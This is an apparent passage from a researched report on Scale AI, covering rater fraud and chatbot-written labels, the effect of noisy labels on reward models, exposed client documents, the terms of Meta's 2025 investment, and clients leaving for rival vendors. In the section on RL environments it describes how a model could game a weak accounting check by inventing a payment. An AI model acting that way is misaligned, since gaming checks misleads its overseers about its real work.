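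All six people who offered to work on the reporters' account were from Kenya. AlgorithmWatch suggests that this may be because so many Kenyans had worked for Remotasks before it left the country. If so, the withdrawal probably pushed some experienced raters into the black market.

Their work was not necessarily worse. One man who used a Canadian account said that good work was the way to keep it, and a mathematician in Nairobi may well grade a proof better than the account's owner would. But a client that had asked for Canadian raters to learn what Canadians prefer would unknowingly have received a Kenyan's opinions.

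### Raters who used chatbots

Scale's supervisors on the Google project were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT. This suggests that raters pasted in chatbot answers often enough to worry Scale, but Inc. did not report how often this happened. Researchers have measured the practice on other platforms.

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They estimated that this would take four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. A worker who used a chatbot to do it in one minute could earn $60 an hour.

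The researchers received 48 summaries from 44 people in June 2023 and kept 46 after removing duplicates. They had trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study. It marked 33% of the new summaries as machine-written with a strict threshold and 46% with a looser one. Because the sample was small, the margins of error run from 20% to 61%. As a check, the researchers recorded workers' keystrokes. Under the strict threshold, the classifier marked as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

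A second experiment, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), gave similar results. About a third of 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that researchers often use, appeared to have used a chatbot. The team then divided 720 workers into nine groups. Estimated chatbot use was 27.6% among workers with no restrictions and 15.9% in a group whose members were asked directly not to use one and saw the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy. Asking workers to answer in their own words made little difference.

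These rates can't be applied to Scale. The researchers chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, but many of Scale's raters compared answers or wrote about specialist subjects. Fear of losing an account could have made chatbot use less common at Scale, or higher pay per task could have made it more common. Chatbots have also improved greatly since 2023.

The experiments are more useful for showing why pasted text is hard to catch. GPTZero, a different tool from the one Scale's supervisors used, detected only six of the ten ChatGPT summaries the researchers tried. Suppose a detector catches 60% of pasted answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones (the 5% is made up for this example). If 200 of 1,000 answers are pasted, it will catch 120, miss 80 and flag 40 honest ones, so a quarter of the flagged answers will be honest.

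Asking workers whether they used a chatbot doesn't work well either. In the second experiment, 31 workers revealed that they had used one by finishing impossibly fast or by pasting in parts of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it.

Chatbot-written summaries might even score higher on a quality check. Veselovsky and colleagues counted how many of an abstract's essential keywords each summary kept, a measure that had closely matched people's ratings of quality in earlier work. Summaries that the classifier marked as machine-made kept 40% of the keywords, compared with 31% for those it marked as human. The machine-made ones were also much more alike, with a similarity score of 45.6% against 27.1% for the human ones. A reviewer who read them one at a time would see good summaries and might not notice how similar they were.

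The researchers warn against treating all chatbot use as cheating, since some clients may be happy for raters to have help. But a client who pays for human writing and receives a chatbot's could have got it much more cheaply by asking the chatbot directly.

### How bad labels change the scores

Low-quality ratings can affect a reward model very differently depending on whether raters click at random or all follow the same shortcut.

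Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, but 30% of the choices the client receives are random clicks. Half of the random clicks go to A by chance, so the share recorded for A is

q = (1 − s) × p + s × 0.5 = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

where p is the share of careful raters who prefer A and s is the share of random clicks. The fitted score gap therefore falls from ln(0.80 / 0.20), about 1.39, to ln(0.71 / 0.29), about 0.90.

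Strong preferences lose the most:

| Careful raters who prefer A | Recorded share with 30% random clicks | True score gap | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 84% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

Even if every careful rater chose A, the recorded share would be only 85%. The reward model would therefore have trouble distinguishing a mistake that nearly everyone objects to, such as dangerous medical advice, from one that only most people object to.

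This also affects the trained model. With the drift penalty β at 1, as in the earlier example, the 80% preference should make the model write A four times as often as B. The random clicks lower that ratio to about 2.4 to 1. The developer could weaken the penalty to compensate, but no single setting would restore all three gaps in the table, because they shrank by different proportions.

Buying more labels of the same quality wouldn't restore the gap either. A million comparisons with 30% random clicks still produce a gap of 0.90, only with less uncertainty. But if the client knows how common the random clicks are, it can reverse the calculation:

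p = (q − s / 2) / (1 − s)

Gold tasks can help estimate s. If careful raters always get them right and people who click at random get half of them right, an average score of 85% means that 30% of the choices are random. This works only if the spammers can't recognise the gold tasks.

Random clicks weaken a preference but don't reverse it, given enough data. A shared shortcut can. If c is the share of shortcut-takers' choices that go to A, the formula becomes

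q = (1 − s) × p + s × c

If the 30% all ask the same chatbot which answer is better and it always picks B, the 80% preference for A is recorded as 56%, and the gap falls to 0.24. If only 70% of careful raters had preferred A, the recorded share would be 49%, and the reward model would score B higher. If the chatbot always picked A instead, the 80% preference would be recorded as 86%.

The usual checks, such as comparing raters with one another, catch random clicking more easily than chatbot use. Two people clicking at random between two options agree only half the time, so the vendor soon notices them, but raters who consult the same chatbot may agree almost every time and look like the best on the project. The 2019 raters who always picked the longest text were a simpler case of the same problem.

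Pasted text has a more direct effect on demonstration data, because the developer trains its model to imitate that data. If many raters use the same chatbot, the new model will pick up that chatbot's style and some of its mistakes. Gibberish does less to shift the model in any particular direction, but it wastes the client's money.

The 30% in these examples is an assumption, not an estimate for Scale. Nobody has published a measurement of how bad labels from Scale affected a released model. Landymore wonders whether spam could help explain the errors in AI Overviews, Google's machine-written search summaries, but offers no evidence. Some Meta researchers later considered Scale's data low quality, according to *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI*, but that is an opinion, not a measurement.

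Google could have tested the effect by training one reward model on all of Scale's data and another on the same data minus the work of people Scale later banned, then comparing how well each predicted trusted raters' choices. If it did, it has not published the result.

### Client files that anyone could open

The evidence of poor confidentiality is stronger because Business Insider's reporters opened the files themselves. They read thousands of pages in 85 Google Docs related to Scale's work for Google, Meta and xAI. The files included instructions and training data, and some were labelled "confidential". Anyone with the link could read the files, and Ticong notes that outsiders could also edit some of them.

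At least seven of the files were confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Business Insider reported that they described what Google thought was wrong with its chatbot Bard, including its trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should improve it. The reporters also found a list of 700 prompts for an xAI project to make the company's chatbot better at conversation, on subjects from plumbing to a zombie apocalypse. Meta's files linked to recordings of good and bad speech, which indicated how expressive Meta wanted its products to sound.

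A competitor could have used all of this. The xAI work was recent, but the material about Bard was probably of limited value by 2025 because Google had replaced Bard with Gemini.

Scale had also left its workers' information publicly accessible. According to Business Insider, some files contained the private email addresses of thousands of contractors, and some named people whom Scale suspected of cheating.

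The ability to edit files put the quality of the data at risk as well as its confidentiality. An outsider who changed "prefer the shorter answer" to "prefer the longer answer" in a set of guidelines could have altered thousands of judgments before anyone noticed. Nobody has reported such tampering, and Business Insider found no sign of a breach, though it would be hard to tell whether a competitor had opened a public link.

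Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from the systems it managed. Meta declined to comment, and Google and xAI did not respond. The change should have prevented new public links, but it would not have affected copies that people had already made.

Scale's recent promise to keep other customers' information from Meta covered only deliberate sharing. Anyone with the open link to Google's instructions, including a Meta employee, could have read them without Scale's help.

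### Why Scale used open links

Scale's contractors called the system "incredibly janky", but it was convenient. Most worked from home on their own computers and moved from project to project, often at short notice. Instructions changed as clients saw the first results, and everyone needed the latest version immediately. A manager could post an open link in a group chat, and people could start straight away.

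Restricting access takes more work. Suppose a project has 1,000 raters and replaces 10% of them each week. If managers share ten documents with each person individually, they have to add 100 people to every document and remove 100 others, which makes 2,000 changes a week. Any mistake may leave a rater unable to work, and raters paid by the task earn nothing while they wait for access.

Scale could have avoided most of this effort. A manager can share a document with a group and then add or remove each person once, which would cut the 2,000 changes to 200. Scale could also have shown the instructions on its own platforms, where raters already had to log in. It probably kept using open links because they were quick and nobody had yet complained strongly enough to make it change.

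An open link also undermines the other controls. A rater whose account Scale had suspended for cheating could still read any document whose address they had saved. The trade in accounts adds to the risk, because the person doing the work may never have given Scale their name.

### Private messages from Meta's users

In August 2025, Business Insider reported that four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots said they had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (recounted by Smith, 2025, in Fortune). The contractors had found the work through Outlier and a rival platform, Alignerr, and said that unredacted personal data were more common on Meta's projects than on similar ones for other companies.

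In this case, the confidential information belonged to the chatbot's users, not to Scale's client. Real conversations are valuable for training because they show what people actually ask, but reviewers can also read any personal details users have shared. Meta said it had strict rules on access to personal data and limited what contractors saw.

The evidence is testimony from four people, so it doesn't show how often this happened or how Outlier compared with Alignerr. It also doesn't show that Scale leaked anything, because Meta had ordered the review of the conversations. Meta could have removed names and phone numbers before sending the conversations out, and was better placed than Scale to do so.

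Scale was still responsible for knowing who was reading them. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether people working on other people's accounts might gain access to sensitive material, the company did not answer directly.

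## June 2025: the terms of Meta's investment

The deal between Meta and Scale began as an attempt to hire Wang. A person familiar with the negotiations told Goldman and Garfinkle that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, contacted Wang in April 2025, invited him to his houses in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto, and proposed that he join Meta. Wang resisted, and said that any deal would have to give Scale's investors a worthwhile return immediately. They talked on and off through May. They started with a proposal for Meta to invest $5 billion in non-voting shares and ended at nearly three times that amount.

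The talks leaked on 8 June, when Carnevali and colleagues reported that Meta might invest more than $10 billion. By 10 June reporters knew about the 49% stake and Wang's new job, though some details were wrong. For example, Albergotti (2025), in *Meta’s $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk*, incorrectly reported that Wang would remain Scale's chief executive. On 11 June CNBC reported that the companies had reached an agreement, according to The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025). The companies announced it late on 12 June.

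Wang left for Meta but kept a seat on Scale's board. Axios reported that only a few of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees went with him. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer and a former Uber Eats executive, became interim chief executive. When Wang came to speak to staff the next day, many of them thought he had already gone, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

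### What Meta paid, and who got the money

Scale gave the price as $14.3 billion. The Information had reported $14.8 billion before the deal was final, and Axios put it at around $15 billion. In its quarterly report, Meta (2025) recorded $13.79 billion of the $14.3 billion as an investment in shares but did not say what the remaining half a billion dollars or so was for. Meta had spent more on only one earlier deal, the $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, according to TheWrap's *Meta Invests $14.3 Billion in Scale AI*.

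The Information's sources said most of the money would go to Scale's existing shareholders, including the venture capital firms Accel, Index Ventures, Founders Fund and Greenoaks, as well as current and former employees. The shareholders would also keep their shares. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* describes the payment as a dividend, which let venture firms return cash to their own backers while still owning part of Scale.

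The deal was very good for Scale's existing shareholders. If Scale paid out the whole $14.3 billion in proportion to people's holdings, someone with 1% of the company received $143 million, when that stake had been worth $138 million at the 2024 valuation of $13.8 billion. They would also still own about 0.5% of Scale afterwards. Lucy Guo, who had left the company in 2018, received $750 million, according to Goldman and Garfinkle.

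Scale's stated value of more than $29 billion is the price divided by the stake:

$14.3 billion / 0.49 ≈ $29.2 billion

This is hard to compare with Scale's earlier valuations because the new money was paid out. In an ordinary funding round, it stays in the company and forms part of its value. The Information gave a valuation of $28 billion "including the cash invested". Subtracting the $14.8 billion investment given in the same report leaves about $13 billion for the business itself, slightly less than in 2024. But Meta got little or none of the cash back, so it was willing to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the business without that cash. Some of that price was presumably for Wang, so it is a poor measure of what Scale's business was worth.

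### Shares without votes

A Scale spokesperson said Meta would have no voting power, according to OODA Loop. If Meta's shares carry no votes, the owners of the other 51% decide every shareholder vote, and each of their votes counts for nearly twice as much as it would if Meta could vote.

Newcomer reported a different arrangement, in which Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not previously controlled Scale. Meta itself would have no votes, but Wang, one of its senior executives, would have 49% of the votes. His own shares, which press reports valued at $5 billion, would then easily have given him a majority. The report relies on one unnamed person familiar with the terms, who spoke before they were final, and neither company seems to have confirmed it. If it is true, Meta's stake is non-voting, but calling it that is rather misleading about how independent Scale is of Meta.

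The shares may also change later. Goldman and Garfinkle's source said they could convert into another kind, and that if Wang left Meta they would do so at a rate of 1.5. For every 100 Scale shares, Meta's 49 would become 73.5 and the others would still have 51. Meta's stake would then be

73.5 / (73.5 + 51) ≈ 59%

The other shareholders, including Wang, would lose about a fifth of their share of the company, which gave him a reason to stay at Meta. Goldman and Garfinkle do not say whether the converted shares would carry votes. If the shares did, Wang's resignation could give Meta control of Scale.

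### The promise to keep buying

Meta also agreed to keep buying from Scale, which said the deal would "substantially expand" their commercial relationship. Neither company published an amount.

The Forbes reporter David Jeans gave the most detailed account, which the financial site TipRanks summarised. Citing one unnamed person who had worked on the deal, Jeans reported that in each of the next five years Meta had to spend at least $450 million, or more than half of its annual "AI spend", on Scale's AI products, "whichever is lower".

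The phrase "AI spend" can't mean everything Meta spends on AI. TheWrap reported that this could reach $72 billion in 2025, and half of that would never be lower than $450 million. The clause makes sense only if it covers the kind of work Scale sells, such as training data. Meta's minimum payment is then

the lower of $450 million and s × D

where D is Meta's annual spending on such work and s is a share slightly above a half. If Meta spends $2 billion in a year, it owes Scale $450 million. If it spends $400 million, it owes a little over $200 million, and if it stops buying this kind of data altogether, it owes nothing.

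The promise therefore protected Scale against losing Meta's business to another vendor, but not against Meta spending less on human data overall. Even so, $450 million was about half of Scale's 2024 revenue, and over five years the minimum could add up to $2.25 billion.

Goldman and Garfinkle's source gave a minimum of $500 million a year and mentioned no alternative. The two figures are close enough to suggest that a commitment of about this size existed. Both may come from the same person, though, and only the Forbes account includes the "whichever is lower" clause.

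Two people told Albergotti, however, that a big part of the investment itself was an advance payment for future data work. This is hard to reconcile with the payout to shareholders, which would have left Scale to pay raters for the promised work out of other funds. It also fits poorly with Meta's accounts, because a company would normally record an advance payment for services separately from the shares it buys. At most, the half a billion dollars that Meta did not record as shares could have been such a payment. Albergotti's sources may have meant the minimum purchases, which reporters did not yet know about.

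### Talent, data or rivals' secrets

In *Why Meta hired Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang*, Nusca (2025) called the deal the world's most expensive "acqui-hire", a purchase made mainly to get a company's people. Zuckerberg had a reason to look for new leadership. In April, Meta had released Llama 4, its latest language model, which many in the industry considered a flop. Critics accused the company of inflating its test results, which Meta denied. Meta had also previewed a larger version, Behemoth, but hadn't released it when the Scale deal was announced.

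The negotiations support this explanation. Zuckerberg asked for Wang before the companies had agreed on an investment, and the conversion clause penalised Scale's shareholders if Wang left. Meta reportedly also held talks about buying Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Safe Superintelligence, a research company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. Neither sold labelled data. On 30 July, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said Wang was leading the whole of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, which included the company's existing research and product teams.

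Wang was an odd choice if Meta mainly needed someone to build a better model. He had always said he was not a researcher, and a researcher at Meta told Goldman and Garfinkle that colleagues would not accept him as their leader. A former manager at Scale thought his talent for recruiting and business made him worth the risk. Few people moved with him, so Meta was paying far more for Wang than for a research team.

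Meta may also have wanted a secure supply of data. Its statement on the deal partly supports this, promising to "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models", and so does the purchase commitment. But Meta had been buying from Scale for six years without owning much of it, and an ordinary contract could have reserved more raters. The minimum purchases also came on top of the $14.3 billion, if the Forbes account is right. Wanting data can explain why Meta chose Scale over a company with no raters, but it doesn't easily explain the price.

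Some observers suspected that Meta wanted to learn what its rivals were doing, or to cut off their supply of data. Wang must have known a lot about these rivals' orders. A former manager described daily two-hour meetings to "review every single account", and an early employee said Wang involved himself in customers' technical problems. Meta was therefore hiring someone with valuable knowledge, but no leaked document or named source has said that this was why it hired him.

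A person close to the deal told Platformer that Scale expected Google and OpenAI to stop using it (*Meta looks for an AI reset*). If Meta expected the same, it could not have counted on fresh information about those companies for long. Ryan Kolln of Appen also doubted that Meta was trying to deprive competitors of data. He thought such a plan would be risky because it is valuable to have vendors with different specialties.

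According to Newcomer, Scale gave its investors a more hopeful account, in which Meta was backing an outside company to help it grow and would share in the benefits. Meta argued that its sales team could sell Scale's services to other businesses, much as Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, and more than replace the lost orders. One investor didn't believe this and said there was no future for "Scale as Scale".

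The evidence for the hire is much stronger than for the other explanations. Data was probably a real but secondary benefit. The idea that Meta invested to get rivals' secrets remains speculation, though Scale's clients had good reason to worry that the deal could expose theirs.

### Why Meta may not have needed approval

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger in the United States usually have to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait while the agencies examine it. The act applies to purchases of assets and voting securities, which are shares that let their owner vote for directors. Someone who buys nonvoting shares generally doesn't have to file, whatever the price. If those shares can convert into voting shares, the buyer may have to file before converting them.

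According to The Decoder, CNBC reported that Meta chose the structure to avoid the regulatory risk of a full takeover. The FTC was already suing Meta for allegedly maintaining a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, and the trial ran from 14 April to 27 May 2025, almost exactly when Zuckerberg and Wang were negotiating.

Microsoft had used a different structure with the chatbot company Inflection in March 2024. It paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models, and hired most of the staff, including the chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Inflection continued as a much smaller company. Meta took a large stake in Scale and left nearly all of Scale's employees in place, so Scale had a better chance of continuing its old business. In both deals, the large company got the leader it wanted and investors got paid, without a formal takeover.

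The agencies can investigate a minority investment and challenge it in court even if it avoids the notification rule. Twelve consumer and competition groups asked the FTC to do this in Public Knowledge's *Investigate Meta’s de facto vertical acquisition of Scale AI* (2025), a letter dated 4 August that they shared with Axios (2025) three days later.

In a vertical acquisition, a company buys its supplier. The groups argued that Meta could raise its rivals' costs by restricting their access to Scale, and could learn their plans through Wang's seat on the board. They cited the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, which warn that even a minority owner may influence a company or see sensitive information. They also accused Meta of deliberately staying just under a 50% threshold for reporting. This last point is misleading because even a 20% voting stake would normally have required a filing at these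 prices, so the stake's lack of votes matters more than its being just under 50%.

The argument about rivals' costs has some merit even though Meta owned less than half of Scale. If Scale turned away an order from Google that would have earned it $100 million in profit, Meta would bear $49 million of that loss, while a full owner would bear all of it. Harming a competitor through a partly owned supplier can therefore be cheaper, provided the minority owner can influence the decision. But Meta had no votes with which to force such a decision. According to the letter itself, Google, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI were ending their work with Scale by choice, which suggests that they depended on it less than the groups claimed.

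The groups' concern about information is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't require Meta to control anything.

On 16 January 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would review acqui-hires by large technology companies. On 4 February, US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department about Meta's deal with Scale and two similar deals, by Google and the chipmaker Nvidia. They asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. They also cited a federal rule that requires the agencies to disregard any device a company uses to avoid its filing obligations and look at the substance of the transaction.

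To use that rule against Meta, the FTC would need to show that avoiding review was the purpose of the structure. CNBC's report suggests that it was, but would not be enough by itself. Neither agency appears to have announced a case against the Scale investment by October 2026. The FTC opened an investigation into Microsoft's deal with Inflection within about three months of that deal.

### What the safeguards covered

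Meta told its shareholders that it did not have "significant influence" over Scale's operations. This was an accounting judgment, not a regulator's finding, and it allowed Meta to leave its share of Scale's profits and losses out of its own results.

Lennon and Levinson set out Scale's safeguards on 18 June. They wrote that Scale would not merge its operations with Meta's or give Meta access to its internal systems. Scale kept each customer's data separate, and Meta's orders would come with the same protections and restrictions as any other customer's. Like any outside director, Wang would have no part in daily management or customer work, would have to keep Scale's information confidential, and would withdraw from matters where he had a conflict of interest.

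Droege told customers the deal was not "a pivot or a winding down". In an interview on 1 July, he said Meta had no preferential access to anything, according to the South China Morning Post's *Scale AI CEO stresses start-up’s independence after Meta deal* (2025).

These rules dealt reasonably well with the most obvious danger, that a Meta engineer would open Google's files. They did less to limit what Wang might learn as a director. He could leave the room when the board discussed a Google contract, but directors also approve budgets and hiring plans. If Scale's forecast included 500 new chemists and Meta hadn't asked for any, he could guess that one of Meta's competitors was working on chemistry. Scale did not announce an outside monitor, so clients had to trust it to apply the rules.

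Clients also had to trust Wang and the employees who left with him, who were still bound to keep clients' information confidential but couldn't forget it. If Wang knew that a rival had spent a year buying a certain kind of data with poor results, he could steer Meta away from the same mistake without revealing a document or consciously breaking a promise. Nobody has published evidence that this happened, and a client would have almost no way to detect it.

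Meta could also influence Scale as a customer. Few other clients could promise an amount equal to half of Scale's revenue from the previous year, although Droege described Meta as a client like any other. If Meta wanted the best mathematicians on its project first, Scale's managers had an obvious reason to agree, even if Meta lacked the votes to require it. Google and OpenAI soon began to withdraw their work, which made Scale more dependent on Meta's business.

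## June 2025 onwards: clients leave and rival suppliers grow

Meta and Scale announced their deal late on 12 June 2025. The next day Reuters reported that Google planned to stop using Scale, and within a week OpenAI confirmed that it was leaving too. Most of the evidence about these departures comes from unnamed sources. OpenAI seems to be the only large client that publicly explained its decision.

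### Google

Five sources told Reuters that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties with the company (*Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say*, 2025). Google had talked to several of Scale's rivals that week and wanted to move all its key contracts away from Scale, according to the report. It had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and one source said it had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025.

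Two sources expected clients to leave quickly because of how data contracts work. A client that buys data in batches can leave by not ordering the next batch. One contractor who had worked on Google tasks told Business Insider that work "may have dried up almost completely" (Nguyen, 2025, *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*).

Google does not seem to have announced that it was cutting ties with Scale. Nguyen writes that Google said it would, but Reuters got that from its sources, and the company declined to comment. Google also declined to comment to Time magazine, but it came close to confirming the split when its spokesperson pointed the magazine to a report that Google was winding down its work with Scale (Perrigo, 2025, *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*).

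Meta's orders could have made up for the loss. Platformer reported that Meta had agreed to "dramatically increase" its spending with Scale. If Google was the largest customer in 2024, Meta spent no more than $150 million that year. Under the reported minimum of $450 million a year, Meta would then spend at least $300 million a year more than in 2024, which is $100 million more than Google had planned to spend. But the minimum falls if Meta buys less data overall, and other clients were leaving too.

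### OpenAI

OpenAI's public position changed in five days. On 13 June its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. "We don't just buy from Scale," she said (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). She argued that AI companies would slow innovation if they froze one another out after every acquisition.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Phasing Out Its Work With Scale AI After Meta Deal* (2025) dates OpenAI's reversal to 18 June. A spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, which had supplied a small fraction of its data. In *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), the spokesperson said the phase-out had begun before Meta invested. OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide.

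These statements are hard to reconcile completely. Friar could have been describing the small amount of work that remained, but she gave no hint that OpenAI meant to end it. Perhaps OpenAI had already reduced its orders and decided to stop only after the deal. TechRepublic's headline, *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta*, is therefore too strong. The spokesperson's account implies that OpenAI started cutting back for other reasons, but it doesn't show that Meta had no effect on the final decision.

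There is some independent support for the earlier start. Forbes and Reuters had both reported, before the spokesperson's statement, that OpenAI was pulling back. But their sources spoke after the Meta talks had leaked, and OpenAI had a reason to play down its relationship with a company that Meta now partly owned.

A small fraction of OpenAI's data could still be a large order for Scale. Garrett Lord, chief executive of the rival vendor Handshake, told Perrigo that each leading AI company spent around $1 billion a year on human data. If OpenAI spent that much and 5% of it went to Scale (a made-up share), it paid Scale $50 million a year, or nearly 6% of Scale's 2024 revenue. Reuters' sources said only that OpenAI spent far less than Google.

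### xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic

One of Reuters' sources said on 13 June that xAI was also looking to leave, and xAI did not respond to Reuters. Three contractors on a group of xAI projects called Xylophone then told Business Insider that their work had been on hold since the Meta announcement, according to Nguyen. This is decent evidence of a pause but weaker evidence that xAI ended the relationship.

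Reuters reported that Microsoft was "backing away" from Scale, but did not say how much Microsoft had been spending or how far it had cut its orders. Microsoft declined to comment.

Anthropic did not respond to Time, and nobody seems to have documented that Anthropic decided to leave Scale. It had been using Surge since at least early 2024, so it may have had little work left at Scale to withdraw.

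### From comparisons to rubrics and environments

OpenAI's explanation refers to a wider change in what labs were buying. By 2025, labs were building reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and agents, which carry out tasks with little help. Perrigo found that the most lucrative training data now came from people with PhDs who wrote down each step they took to solve a problem.

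Comparisons by generalists had worked well for everyday questions. But a generalist comparing two chatbot summaries of a 40-page lease would pick the clearer one, probably without reading the lease. The reward model would then learn to favour clear summaries, but not to penalise one that left out a clause making the tenant pay for roof repairs.

Labs could instead pay a lawyer to read the lease and write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading any summary of it:

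| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the rent rises every year | 3 |
| Warns that the tenant pays for roof repairs | 4 |
| Says that the tenant cannot leave before the third year | 3 |
| Invents a clause that is not in the lease | −5 |

A second language model then checks each summary against the list. The score is

score = points earned / 10

A summary that covers the rent and the roof but omits the early exit scores 0.7. An elegantly written summary that omits the roof and invents a clause scores 0.1, although the generalist might well have preferred it.

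In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the training program compares each score with their average:

advantage = score − average score

If four summaries score 1.0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and their advantages are +0.5, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely, without the lawyer having to read any of them.

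This can justify a high price. Reuters reported that a single expert annotation could cost as much as $100. If a rubric cost that much and the model practised on the lease 500 times, the expert work would cost 20 cents per graded answer, plus computing. However, the rubric is useful only for this lease, so a lab relying on rubrics needs a large and varied collection of them. A reward model, by contrast, can apply what it learned from one comparison to other prompts.

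A reinforcement-learning environment gives the model a task. For example, the model gets a working copy of a shop's accounting software, in which the books and the bank balance differ by $540 because someone entered an invoice twice. The model can search, open and change records. When it finishes, a program checks whether the balances match, the duplicate is gone and every other entry is unchanged. The model scores 1 if it passes all three checks and 0 otherwise.

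People still have to design those checks. If the program checked only the balances, the model could pass by inventing a $540 payment, and training would reward the false accounting. A bookkeeper would probably anticipate this sooner than a programmer would.

The task also has to be the right difficulty. If the model makes 64 attempts and succeeds 5% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one works. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance is only 6%. When every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens when every attempt succeeds, so a lab has to replace its environments as its model improves.

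These products need fewer people to click through comparisons and more experts and software engineers. Scale had some of both, and Outlier had been recruiting specialists since 2023. But Scale's advantage in organising a very large workforce mattered less, and a new company with a few hundred good lawyers could compete for an order.

Leaks of rubrics and environments are also more damaging than leaks of comparisons. A competitor could use the lease rubric or the accounting environment immediately, whereas comparisons are tied to one lab's model.

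### Why the clients left

Fear of revealing its plans to Meta best explains why Google left Scale. Google had planned to increase its spending with Scale by a third, but within days of the news of Meta's investment it was trying to leave. Five of Reuters' sources said Meta's competitors worried about revealing their research priorities and plans. The sources expected Scale's carmakers and government clients, which did not compete with Meta's models, to stay.

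The fear was reasonable even if Scale kept every promise. Perrigo's industry sources said that labs tend to arrive at the same training methods eventually, so a lab stays ahead partly by keeping its methods secret for longer. A former employee told Forbes that most of Scale's contracts required it to delete a client's data when a project ended. Wang and his colleagues could still remember what they had learned about the client's work.

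Three sources told Reuters, however, that Google had been looking for other suppliers for more than a year, so fear of Meta cannot explain why it started. The search would have begun before June 2024, around the time that spam was filling Scale's Bulba Experts project, and the spam and the search may be connected. But Google planned to spend more with Scale in 2025, so any dissatisfaction with quality was not enough to make it leave. It may just have wanted to avoid depending on one company.

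The open Google Docs probably did not cause these departures, since Business Insider reported on the documents only after the clients had started to leave.

The best evidence that data quality mattered comes from Meta, which had no reason to worry about Scale revealing its data to Meta. TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* reported, citing five people, that Meta's superintelligence unit, TBD Labs, was using Mercor and Surge to train its next models. Some of Meta's researchers considered Scale's data poor. But labs commonly use several vendors, so the extra suppliers alone don't prove that Meta was unhappy with Scale.

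The shift towards expert work fits the timing of OpenAI's departure better than Google's. In June 2025, the OpenAI spokesperson said the company had come to doubt Scale over the previous six to twelve months. OpenAI had released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, nine months earlier, in September 2024. One unnamed person told Metz that OpenAI had increasingly turned to newer vendors such as Mercor. But a gradual change in demand would not explain why Google and xAI withdrew in the same week.

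Scale's position was therefore probably weakening before the deal, and the deal made it much worse. Google and OpenAI could also leave more easily because they had already found other suppliers by the time Meta bought its stake.

### What the rivals gained

Rival executives quickly told reporters that their businesses were doing well. Ryan Kolln of Appen compared the disruption to a pipeline exploding between Russia and Europe. TechRepublic reported that Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, described a "huge influx of demand" from clients leaving Scale. Few of the companies gave numbers that can be compared.

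| Company | Claim in June 2025 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | $50 million | Potential contracts added in two weeks |
| Handshake | Tripled "overnight" | Demand, with no starting figure |
| Labelbox | "Hundreds of millions" of dollars | New revenue its chief executive expected by the end of 2025 |

The Labelbox forecast looks too high. About six and a half months of 2025 remained, so Google's planned spending with Scale for the rest of the year was roughly $108 million. Even if OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI had each been spending as much as Google, the four could have moved only about $430 million to other suppliers. Labelbox would have needed nearly half of that to make $200 million, while Turing, Handshake and Mercor were all claiming a share.

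Handshake was building a network of PhDs and other experts. Newcomer reported that Handshake was getting requests for people in finance, law, medicine, music theory and English literature. Invisible and Prolific also competed for human-data work, but neither seems to have published what it gained from Scale's losses. Uber was also selling data work.

Surge already had more revenue than Scale, with a reported $1.2 billion in 2024. During 2025 it held talks with outside investors for the first time, and reported valuations ranged from $15 billion to $25 billion. It does not appear to have published its revenue for 2025 or 2026.

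Mercor grew especially fast. Three school friends founded it in 2023, and at first it used AI to recruit technology workers. Investors valued it at $2 billion in early 2025 and at $10 billion by April 2026, when it had about 400 employees.

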